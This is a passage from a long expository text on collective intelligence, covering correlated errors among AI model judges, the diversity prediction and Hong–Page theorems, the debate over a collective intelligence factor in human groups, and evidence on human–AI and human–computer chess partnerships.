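Different models tend to make the same errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of a hundred people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that level, nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and any number of similar models would be equivalent to at most about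 2.6. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

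Some of these shared errors may be cases where the models reasonably read a sentence differently from most people. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kohli got a similar result, 2.0 effective judges, when the models had to pick the better of two responses. More accurate models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models that are individually accurate, and between models from the same developer.

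### The diversity prediction theorem

For numerical guesses, there is an exact relation between a crowd's accuracy and the variety of its guesses. The diversity prediction theorem, associated with the social scientist Scott Page, states that the crowd's error equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the guesses. If the true value is *θ*, the guesses are *x₁* to *xₙ* and their mean is *c*, then

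*(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − c)²*

Suppose there are 100 passengers on a ferry and three people guess 94, 103 and 133. The mean is 110, so the crowd's squared error is 10², or 100. The individual squared errors are 36, 9 and 1,089, which average 378. The guesses differ from their own mean by 16, 7 and 23, and the squares of these differences average 278. As the theorem requires, 378 − 278 = 100.

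The theorem is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any guesses, independent or not, provided that the crowd's guess is the mean and errors are squared. Since diversity can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. But the theorem doesn't determine whether the crowd beats its best member. In the ferry example, two of the three people were closer than the crowd, and one of them was off by only 3. If the guesses had been 88, 106 and 109, the mean would have been 101, and the crowd would have beaten all three.

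The two terms on the right of the formula are not independent, so adding diversity does not always make the crowd more accurate. Diversity improves the average guess when individual errors fall on opposite sides of the truth. But if the third person had guessed 163 instead of 133, diversity would have risen from 278 to 938, and the crowd's squared error would have risen from 100 to 400, because the new guess raises the average individual error by more than it raises diversity. For this reason, Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects to treating ability and diversity as symmetrical in this theorem.

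Copies of one model usually make similar errors, which limits what averaging their answers can achieve. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave ten models Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity, and averaged the answers on a logarithmic scale. About 87% of the squared error came from the model's own bias on each question, which all its copies share, so even infinitely many copies could remove only about 13% of the error. Averaging helped much more with five small models from different developers. Their average was typically off by a factor of about 28, compared with about 63 for the best of the five. On questions with one correct answer, the same five as a group scored 7.8 points above their average member but 2.5 points below their best.

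### The Hong–Page theorem

In voting and averaging, each member answers the whole question alone. Lu Hong and Page instead studied solvers who take turns improving one solution. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they conclude that a randomly chosen team can do better than a team of the best individual solvers, a result Page later called "diversity trumps ability". Singer and Garzino Demo rely partly on this result to argue for diverse teams of AI agents.

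The model has a finite set of possible solutions. *V(x)* is the value of solution *x*, and a solver is a rule *φ* that turns *x* into another solution *φ(x)* or leaves it alone. In the corrected form of the theorem, the main assumptions are these:

1. All solvers agree on the value of each solution, and none ever makes a solution worse, so *V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x)*.
2. A solver who works on its own result gets no further, so *φ(φ(x)) = φ(x)*.
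3. From some starting point, each solver gets stuck short of the best solution.
4. Wherever a solution is not the best, at least one solver can improve it.
5. One solver has a higher average score than any other.
6. A team works in relay, and stops only when no member can improve the solution.

Solvers are drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. By the theorem, there are, with probability one, numbers *N₁* and *N* such that a group of *N₁* randomly drawn solvers outperforms a group of the *N₁* individually best solvers from *N* random draws.

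Romaniega gives a small example with three solvers and four solutions. Each entry in the table is the solution reached from the starting point on the left.

| Start (value) | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | 1 and 2 in relay | 2 and 3 in relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b | d | c |
| b (0.50) | b | c | b | d | c |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c | d | c |
| d (1.00) | d | d | d | d | d |
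| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, but a thousand copies of it would still average 0.75, because each copy gets stuck at b. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and solver 1 can then reach the best solution from there. Romaniega writes that no team without solver 1 can outperform it in this example. That is wrong for the average score, which the theorem uses, because solvers 2 and 3 together average 0.81.

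In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem was false as published. Hong and Page had assumed only that some solver would move away from any solution short of the best, but a team can move back and forth between two equally good solutions without making progress. Assuming that no two solutions are equally good fixes the error. Her main objection is that the corrected theorem is trivial. It assumes that each solver sometimes fails to find the best solution and that all of them together always find it, so it follows almost immediately that the whole group outperforms any one member.

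Thompson also argues that the theorem has nothing to do with hiring, although Page had suggested it did. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick each solver at least once, which gives a team that never gets stuck. Ten thousand throws will pick the best solver far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of the same one. Employers don't choose between teams like these. Under the second assumption, the copies also can't divide the work. Thompson writes that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, which ten people probably wouldn't do. Exact copies are realistic for AI models, but the second assumption usually isn't, because copies can give different answers to the same question and an operator can assign each a different part of the work.

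Daniel Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that Thompson's criticisms are wrong, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity. His claim is too strong, because her counterexample is correct and her point about copies limits what anyone can infer from the theorem. The computer simulation published with the theorem gives defenders a better case, because it does not depend on all the theorem's assumptions.

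Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated this simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They gave each of 2,000 points on a circle a random height between 1 and 100. A solver was an ordered list of three step lengths, each from 1 to 12, and it moved forward by one of those steps whenever doing so reached a higher point. Nine random solvers working in relay reached an average height of 94.82, against 92.53 for the nine best individuals, and the random team won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best solvers tended to use the same few step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

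Thompson had also reproduced the result, but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. When she chose teams for maximum diversity, they did worse than typical random teams. Grim and colleagues reply that she used Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which rates the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues chose teams, without randomness, to cover as many different step lengths as possible, those teams beat the random ones. This is good evidence that variety of method explains the result within the model.

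The same researchers found that the result depends on the kind of problem. On a completely random landscape, a solver that does best on one problem has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in height, ability began to carry over between problems, and beyond a moderate degree of smoothness a team of the best individuals slightly outperformed the random team. The random team did better again when solvers could use a wider range of step lengths. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. Singer and Garzino Demo write that diverse groups "can be expected to outperform expert groups" on sufficiently difficult problems. Neither the theorem nor the 2019 simulations,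 which Singer co-wrote, support a claim that strong.

### Pooling judgements and dividing work

Condorcet's theorem and the diversity prediction theorem are about pooling, in which members answer the same question and a rule combines their answers. A majority vote can only return an answer that some member gave. An average can be a number that nobody guessed, but it still answers a question that each member could attempt. Pooling therefore makes a group more reliable without giving it a new kind of ability.

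Greater reliability on each decision can matter a great deal in a long task. If twenty decisions in a row must all be right, a voter who is right 60% of the time will succeed about once in 27,000 attempts. If 101 such voters, acting independently, settle each decision by majority, they will succeed about two times in three. This calculation assumes that someone has already broken the task into those twenty decisions.

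Division of labour can give a group abilities that no member has. In Romaniega's table, for example, no solver can get from a to d alone, but solvers 1 and 2 can do it together. Page similarly attributes the gains from diversity in problem solving, in *Making the Difference*, to combinations of tools that achieve more than the tools do separately, and not to the spreading of risk across a portfolio. How much time a group saves by dividing work is a separate matter, which depends on the work's parallelizability (λ), the exponent that determines how much faster the work goes with more workers.

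In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) compared people who each built on the previous person's solution with groups whose members worked separately and then kept the best solution. Which did better depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, keeping the best of *N* attempts succeeds with probability *1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*, provided that somebody can recognise a correct answer.

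The relay in the Hong–Page model needs a similar check at every step, which the model provides by assuming that no solver ever makes a solution worse. Real solvers can make a solution worse, and the next solver may build on the mistake. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies read each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy on the school mathematics problems was a percentage point lower with thirty copies than with five. They suggest that once several copies shared a wrong intermediate result, the others became more likely to adopt it.

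## Experiments on human groups

The theorems do not show how people behave in groups. People may recognise a colleague's good idea, or they may talk each other into a mistake. Psychologists have studied this in laboratories, mostly by giving small groups puzzles to solve for an hour or two. Some have investigated whether a group has a general intelligence of its own.

### The c factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on most others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups, in two studies with a total of 699 people.

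In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made a moral judgement, planned a shopping trip and typed a text. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 between tasks. The researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain such correlations. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores and the second for 18%. The researchers named the first factor *c*, for collective intelligence, and calculated each group's *c* score from its results, giving more weight to the tasks most closely related to the factor.

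The 43% is less impressive than it looks, because even five unrelated tasks would give 20%. If *k* tasks all correlate with each other at *r*, the first factor accounts for *(1 + (k − 1)r)/k* of the variation, which is 42% for five tasks with a correlation of 0.28. In a later experiment by Barlow and Dennis, the first factor accounted for 42% of the variation even though only half the correlations between tasks were positive. They rejected the idea of a general factor in their groups.

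Better evidence is that *c* predicted performance on a new task. Each group ended the session by playing checkers against a computer, and the groups' *c* scores had a correlation of 0.52 with their results. The correlation was 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for that of the most intelligent member, and neither was statistically significant. In the second study, 152 groups of two to five people finished with an architectural design task, and again *c* predicted the result but the members' intelligence did not. When 63 people did the design task alone, their intelligence did predict their results, with a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.18 for the groups' average intelligence. The difference between those two correlations could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

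Woolley and colleagues also looked for what distinguishes groups with high *c* scores. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction made no clear difference. Three other things did:

- Members' average score on "Reading the Mind in the Eyes", a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, had a correlation of 0.26 with *c*.
- Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower scores. The correlation between *c* and the unevenness of speaking turns was −0.41, among the groups that wore badges to record who spoke.
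- The proportion of women had a correlation of 0.23, which the researchers attributed largely to women's higher scores on the eyes test.

These correlations don't establish that more equal talking would raise a group's score, because nobody told some groups to share the conversation and others to let one person dominate. Equal talking might instead be a sign that everyone in the group has something useful to contribute.

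The *c* factor measures how groups differ from one another, not whether they outperform individuals. It would exist even if every group did worse than its best member.

### The dispute about members' own ability

The largest body of supporting evidence is Riedl, Kim and colleagues' *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), which pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and *c* accounted for 44% of the variation, almost the same as in 2010. How the members worked together was the best predictor of *c*, followed by individual skill and then group composition. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, the collaboration process was about twice as important as individual skill.

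All 22 studies came from the team that proposed the factor and its collaborators, and independent researchers have had much less success reproducing it. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples, seven of them independent of Woolley and her co-authors. The original team reproduced the factor in every attempt, but every independent attempt failed at least partly. The teams used different tasks, so this needn't mean that anyone did anything wrong. Online communication doesn't explain the difference. Engel, Woolley and colleagues, in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (2014), found the factor both in groups that met in person and in groups that could only type. But Barlow, in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, reports that typing groups did not show it.

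One criticism is that the factor is a statistical artefact. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and found that the general factor explained very little of the performance on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups had hardly tried. A few such groups would score badly on every task, which alone would produce positive correlations between tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that their critics had misread the evidence and that the data did not support the low-effort explanation. They agreed that the measures needed improvement. The 2010 finding that motivation did not predict *c* supports their reply, though people may not honestly report being bored.

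A more serious possibility is that *c* is mostly the members' own intelligence. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ. Neither equal turn-taking nor the number of women raised a group's score. The group tasks, such as finding missing letters and completing patterns, closely resembled ordinary IQ test items, so it is not very surprising that people who are good at them alone are also good at them together.

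*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent independent test, which also used tasks of this kind. In it, 105 pairs of Australian students chose a product to match a customer's wishes, solved numerical trick questions and completed patterns. A single factor fitted the pairs' accuracy on all three tasks, but its correlation with the members' average intelligence was 0.65, against 0.15 in the 2010 experiments. Members' confidence predicted a pair's score about as well as their intelligence did. Skill at reading emotions also helped, although the researchers had expected it not to and used a different test from Woolley's. Equal turn-taking made no difference.

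Blanchard and colleagues suggest that social skills matter more for open-ended tasks, which made up much of the original set. That may be true, but it isn't evidence for a general factor. They also cite a comparison by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found a single factor only for tasks with a clear method and one right answer. Open-ended tasks such as planning and creative work seemed to depend on several separate abilities.

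The number of factors is therefore uncertain as well. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted better than one, though even the two-factor model fitted the data poorly. The first factor resembled reasoning ability and the second resembled vocabulary. None of Woolley's three predictors correlated significantly with the groups' scores. But with 29 groups a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant, so the experiment would probably have missed effects as small as those of the eyes test and the proportion of women. Woolley has since moved towards a more complicated model. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed data from 1,356 groups and preferred a hierarchy with three components, which they call collective memory, attention and reasoning. It fitted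 best in established groups that had had time to learn to work together.

A *c* score is useful in practice mainly if it predicts something outside the test. Rowe and colleagues' 2021 review pooled nine results from 857 groups and found an average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on a later task, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 in the few studies that measured it, but earlier reviews of group performance, which drew on far more research, had put that correlation at 0.28. Nearly all the results for *c* came from the original team. On present evidence, a short test of the whole group predicts its later work no better than the members' IQ scores do.

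Random assignment also tends to hide the effect of ability. Three people drawn at random usually include someone stronger and someone weaker, so groups differ less in average intelligence than individuals do. Members' ability could matter a great deal to an employer who can fill a whole team with exceptional people, even if it hardly matters in such an experiment.

### Groups against their best member

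In Blanchard and colleagues' experiment, pairs were more accurate than their average member on every test. Participants answered most questions alone and then again with a partner, so we can estimate how much of the available knowledge a pair used. The last column below shows roughly what a pair would score if it gave the right answer whenever either member had it, assuming the members' errors were unrelated.

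| Test | Average member | Pair | If either member's right answer always prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trick questions | 48% | 70% | 73% |
| Choosing a product | 58% | 74% | 83% |
| Australian geography | 71% | 75% | 92% |

One trick question involves a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but anyone who hears the right answer, 5 cents, can check it. Partners can't check answers to the geography questions in this way, such as whether New South Wales or Victoria has more people, so they have to guess whose memory is better. This probably explains why pairs came close to the ceiling on the trick questions and gained little on geography. The true ceilings are somewhat lower than the table suggests, because hard questions are hard for both partners. A second attempt may also have helped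 even without a partner.

About a third of the pairs did markedly better together than expected from their members' individual intelligence. Their conversations were less equal than those of the weakest pairs. Blanchard and colleagues think the more knowledgeable partner may have taken the lead, which would make sense when a question has one right answer.

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) compared groups directly with the best individual. Their 1,200 participants had to assign students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and rules limited who could live together or next door. The researchers could make the problem harder by adding students, rooms and rules without changing anything else. They first measured each participant's ability, then had participants solve similar problems either alone or in groups of three.

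On the complex problems, groups were as fast as the fastest of a comparable set of individuals and more efficient than the most efficient one, where efficiency is solution quality divided by time taken. On simple problems this advantage disappeared because the effort of coordinating outweighed the benefit. Groups also tried more solutions and a wider variety of them, but the best individual still found better solutions. The efficiency measure uses elapsed time, so it doesn't account for a group using three people's labour. For someone who cared only about quality and could wait, it would have been better to have three people work separately and keep the best answer.

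### When people see each other's answers

Members can also affect each other without discussion. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, points out that people in a crowd experiment usually try to give their own best answer and don't know how the experimenter will combine it with others. If they can see the other answers, they may change theirs.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how seeing other people's answers affects a crowd's estimates in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, to estimate quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Everyone answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some groups saw nothing, some saw the average of the group's answers, and some saw every answer. In the groups that saw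 the average or every answer, the estimates moved closer together and participants became more confident, but the crowd as a whole did not become more accurate. The truth was also more often near the edge of the range of answers or outside it, which made the range a misleading guide to the uncertainty.

This is less damaging than the paper's title suggests. The diversity prediction theorem implies that if guesses become less diverse while the crowd's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. Simon Farrell made this point in a reply published the same year. Seeing other answers helped the students, even though it did not make the average of their guesses more accurate.

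Later work found that influence can also improve the average. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) placed people in online networks of 40. In some networks everyone saw the answers of the same number of neighbours, and in others everyone saw the answers of one central person. Where influence was equal, the group's average became more accurate as people revised their guesses, because those closer to the truth tended to change their answers less and the rest moved towards them. In the centralised networks the result depended on the central person, and the average was more likely to get worse. Sharing answers is therefore risky mainly when a few people have much more influence than their accuracy warrants.

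### Groups that build on earlier work

None of these experiments lasts long enough for knowledge to accumulate. An hour-long test can show how well a few people share information, and whether they do better together or apart, on problems that one person can understand. A civilisation gets most of its ability from things that such a test leaves out, including specialists with years of training, institutions, and methods developed by earlier generations. A *c* score also wouldn't mean much for a civilisation, because it only measures a group relative to the average group, which is set at zero. It therefore requires many comparable groups and gives no absolute level of ability.

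Researchers study accumulation by replacing generations with rounds of a game or with successive sets of volunteers. Most of these experiments test part of the collective brain hypothesis, the idea that larger and better connected populations develop more complex technology.

In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game. Players watched a demonstration of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made their own over repeated rounds. They could look at what others had made and copy it. Larger groups were less likely to lose the technique for the net, improved on existing designs more often, and more often kept both tools in use. Part of the reason is that a larger group is more likely to include someone who remembers the demonstration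 well, and one such person is enough if the others can copy.

In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014) had participants learn to recreate a picture with image-editing software, using guidance from either one or five members of the previous "generation". Over ten generations, those with five teachers became steadily better, while those with one teacher did not improve. A second experiment started with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but it declined faster when each learner had only one teacher. In the last generation of each experiment, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one. However, both experiments tested access to teachers, and a large population provides more teachers only if its members are in contact.

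Seeing more examples does not always help people improve a design. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) asked 543 people to make paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four people from the previous generation. Flight distances improved over the generations only when participants saw one person's planes. Those who saw more people's planes had better ones to copy, but they apparently had too much to remember and were worse at picking out the best. The benefit of a larger group therefore depends on whether learners can tell which examples are worth copying.

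Too much contact can also be a disadvantage. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had groups of six develop a remedy for a virus in a computer game by combining ingredients. In some groups everyone could see everyone else's results, while others were split into subgroups that had only occasional contact. The fully connected groups quickly copied their most successful member, so everyone worked on variations of the same remedy. The divided groups continued to develop several approaches and later combined them into complex remedies that no fully connected group found. But the experimenters had designed the game so that the best remedies required ingredients from two separate lines of development. On a problem with one good line of development, keeping people apart would mostly delay the spread of each improvement.

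## Studies of people working with machines

Each generation inherits tools, from notebooks to computers. Some writers hold that these tools do part of the thinking rather than just helping people think. Whether or not that is true, researchers can measure how well people and machines perform together.

### Tools as part of the thinking system

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. His paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, suggest hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. He expected machines alone to outdo the brain at most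 things eventually, so the partnership would be temporary, though it might last ten years or five hundred.

Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), treated a trained person and that person's language, tools and methods as one system. He called his aim intelligence amplification, a term he credited to W. Ross Ashby and that Vinge later used. The person's native ability stays the same, and the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system. In this sense, Engelbart wrote, people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries. To show how much depends on the tools, he tied a pencil to a brick. His writing became slower, larger and less precise, and he argued that a civilisation with only such pencils would have developed different commerce and government. The demonstration shows that a worse tool can limit what a capable person does, but it doesn't show how much a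 better tool can help.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a system with several people in it. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treated the navigation team of a US Navy ship as a single cognitive system. Near land, the team had to mark the ship's position on a chart every few minutes. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, summarises the procedure:

1. Two people each sight a landmark and read off its direction.
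2. They report the directions by telephone to a third person, who writes them in a log.
3. A fourth draws the two lines of sight on the chart, and the ship is where they cross.

Each step is easy for the person who does it, but together the steps compute the position. Hutchins concluded that a group's abilities depend on its organisation, so nobody can predict them from the members' abilities alone. However, one navigator with enough time could do every step, so the team mainly gains speed here.

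In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) make the bolder claim that a tool can literally be part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. Because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that he already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as she did before she thought about it. Not every tool qualifies, but Otto's notebook does because he rarely acts without consulting it, can reach it easily and trusts its contents automatically. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would usually not meet such criteria, but that another person could, such as one partner in an unusually interdependent couple.

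Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that being coupled to a mind is not the same as being part of it. For example, the nerve cells that lead to a muscle are coupled to it but aren't part of it. Adams and Aizawa propose that genuine mental states have meaning in their own right, whereas words in a notebook have meaning only by social convention. They admit that psychology has no settled account of what makes a process cognitive. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind and notes that Adams and Aizawa accept it as a logical possibility.

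Adams and Aizawa are right about coupling in general, but Clark and Chalmers don't rely on coupling alone. They argue that Otto's notebook plays the same role as memory, so the disagreement is over whether playing that role is enough to make it part of his mind. A definition of superintelligence based on results doesn't require an answer, because Otto finds the museum with his notebook either way. The answer matters only for whether Otto himself has become more capable or is just using a good tool.

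### Augmentation and synergy

A partnership between a person and a machine achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than either of them alone. A hospital that has to leave the decision to a doctor needs only augmentation. Anyone who is free to let the machine decide needs synergy, because without it either the person or the machine would do at least as well alone.

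*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation) by 0.64, enough to move a typical person to about the 74th percentile of those working alone. But the combinations showed no synergy on average, doing worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

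The results behind these averages varied widely. The combination beat people working alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. The kind of task also mattered. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better partner by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19, but this estimate is based on only 34 results and the difference could be due to chance.

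One of the experiments gave people advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. On pictures of birds they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. For questions with a right answer, the accuracy of such a pair is

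*pair = AI + corrected − spoiled*

where *corrected* is the share of questions on which the person replaces a wrong answer from the AI with the right one, and *spoiled* is the share on which the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The difference between the two was +17 percentage points for the birds and −4 for the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

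The formula also implies that people have less to contribute as AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a person can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, and will lower it by spoiling more than one answer in a hundred. Otto's kind of trust doesn't help, because a user who automatically accepts everything a machine produces corrects none of its mistakes, so the pair is exactly as accurate as the machine alone.

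### Results with newer models

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the 2024 analysis mostly covers systems older than the leading language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI and found almost the same pattern. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers, reading them and extracting the numbers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
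|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 74 papers | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Combination compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The new estimate of synergy comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. Without eight outliers, the loss shrinks to 0.20, which is still statistically significant. Comparing the pair with whichever partner scored higher also exaggerates the loss slightly, because luck can decide which partner that is, but only when the two are about equally good. The estimate of augmentation may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so many of the models in it are probably well behind the best in use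 in late 2026.

Dividing the work seems to help. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This may be because people who do their own part don't have to judge the AI's answer to the same question. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few to establish a gain.

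Much of what a person and an AI know between them goes unused. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested rules for choosing between a person's answer and an AI's. On one set of 717 questions, people alone were right 46.1% of the time and the better of two AI models 53.4%. The best rule only matched that model. A perfect rule, which chose the right answer whenever the person or the model had it, would have reached 70.4%. Some of that 17-point gap is probably lucky guesses no rule could have identified. The rest reflects the problem Blanchard and colleagues' students had with geography, which is that a pair often has the right answer but can't recognise it.

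Synergy does sometimes occur with current models. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a standard formula recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a person made the final decision. This chain scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two shorter chains (the formula with a person, or the formula with a model). Chance differences between participants are very unlikely to explain this, but everyone faced the same three sequences of customer demand, and the result might not hold for other sequences.

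### Human–computer chess teams

Chess offers a longer history of how a partnership changes as the machine improves. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls wondering what would happen if people and computers played as partners instead. In June 1998 he and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a chess program. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The programs caught tactical mistakes for both players, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

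From 2005, online "freestyle" tournaments accepted any mixture of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first major one against teams that included grandmasters. strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer* quotes Kasparov as saying that their skill at coaching their computers made up for their opponents' better understanding of chess and more powerful machines. He called the winning formula "weak human + machine + better process". In the same period Arno Nickel, a grandmaster of correspondence chess who could consult ordinary programs, won two games and drew one against Hydra, the most powerful chess computer of the day. These players improved on their programs' play, probably because they could tell when a program's evaluation was unreliable and make it search deeper.

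The advantage of human–computer chess teams over programs playing alone didn't last. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see what a person still added to the best programs. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program playing alone came first and the best human–computer team came third. That year, Kasparov still believed a team with a suitable operator could beat the best machines.

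Players now win few games in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move and may use any program. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, held before strong programs existed, with twelve more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In the 32nd, which ended in 2022, nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to a forum discussion, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. One participant in the discussion remembered a tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game. A reader's comment under ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* describes an event with a new scoring system that gives three points to a player who is ahead in material at the end of a drawn game and one point to the opponent.

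These draws make it hard to tell whether the people still contribute. The Spectator Australia points out that better players make fewer mistakes and so draw more often, and that matches between programs have even fewer decisive games than matches between people. Most experts believe perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, even a brilliant human partner can't help a program beat an opponent that makes no mistakes. People may have stopped improving results partly because programs became better at evaluating positions, and partly because little room for improvement remained.

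Few other activities have such a low ceiling, and chess is unusual in other ways. The program has all the information about the position that its human partner has, every game has a clear result, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times. The human contribution will probably disappear first in work that shares these features, such as writing programs that a computer can test automatically. A shop manager, by contrast, may know about a coming festival that isn't in the machine's data, though the owner can remove that advantage by adding the information.

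People also choose which problems to work on, as Licklider expected, and neither chess nor the meta-analyses measure how well they do it. The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone but can do with the other's help, which are exactly the cases where a human–technology system would have a new ability. The average loss applies to work that both partners could already do separately, so it doesn't show that people and machines can't achieve anything new together.

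### Software that links crowds

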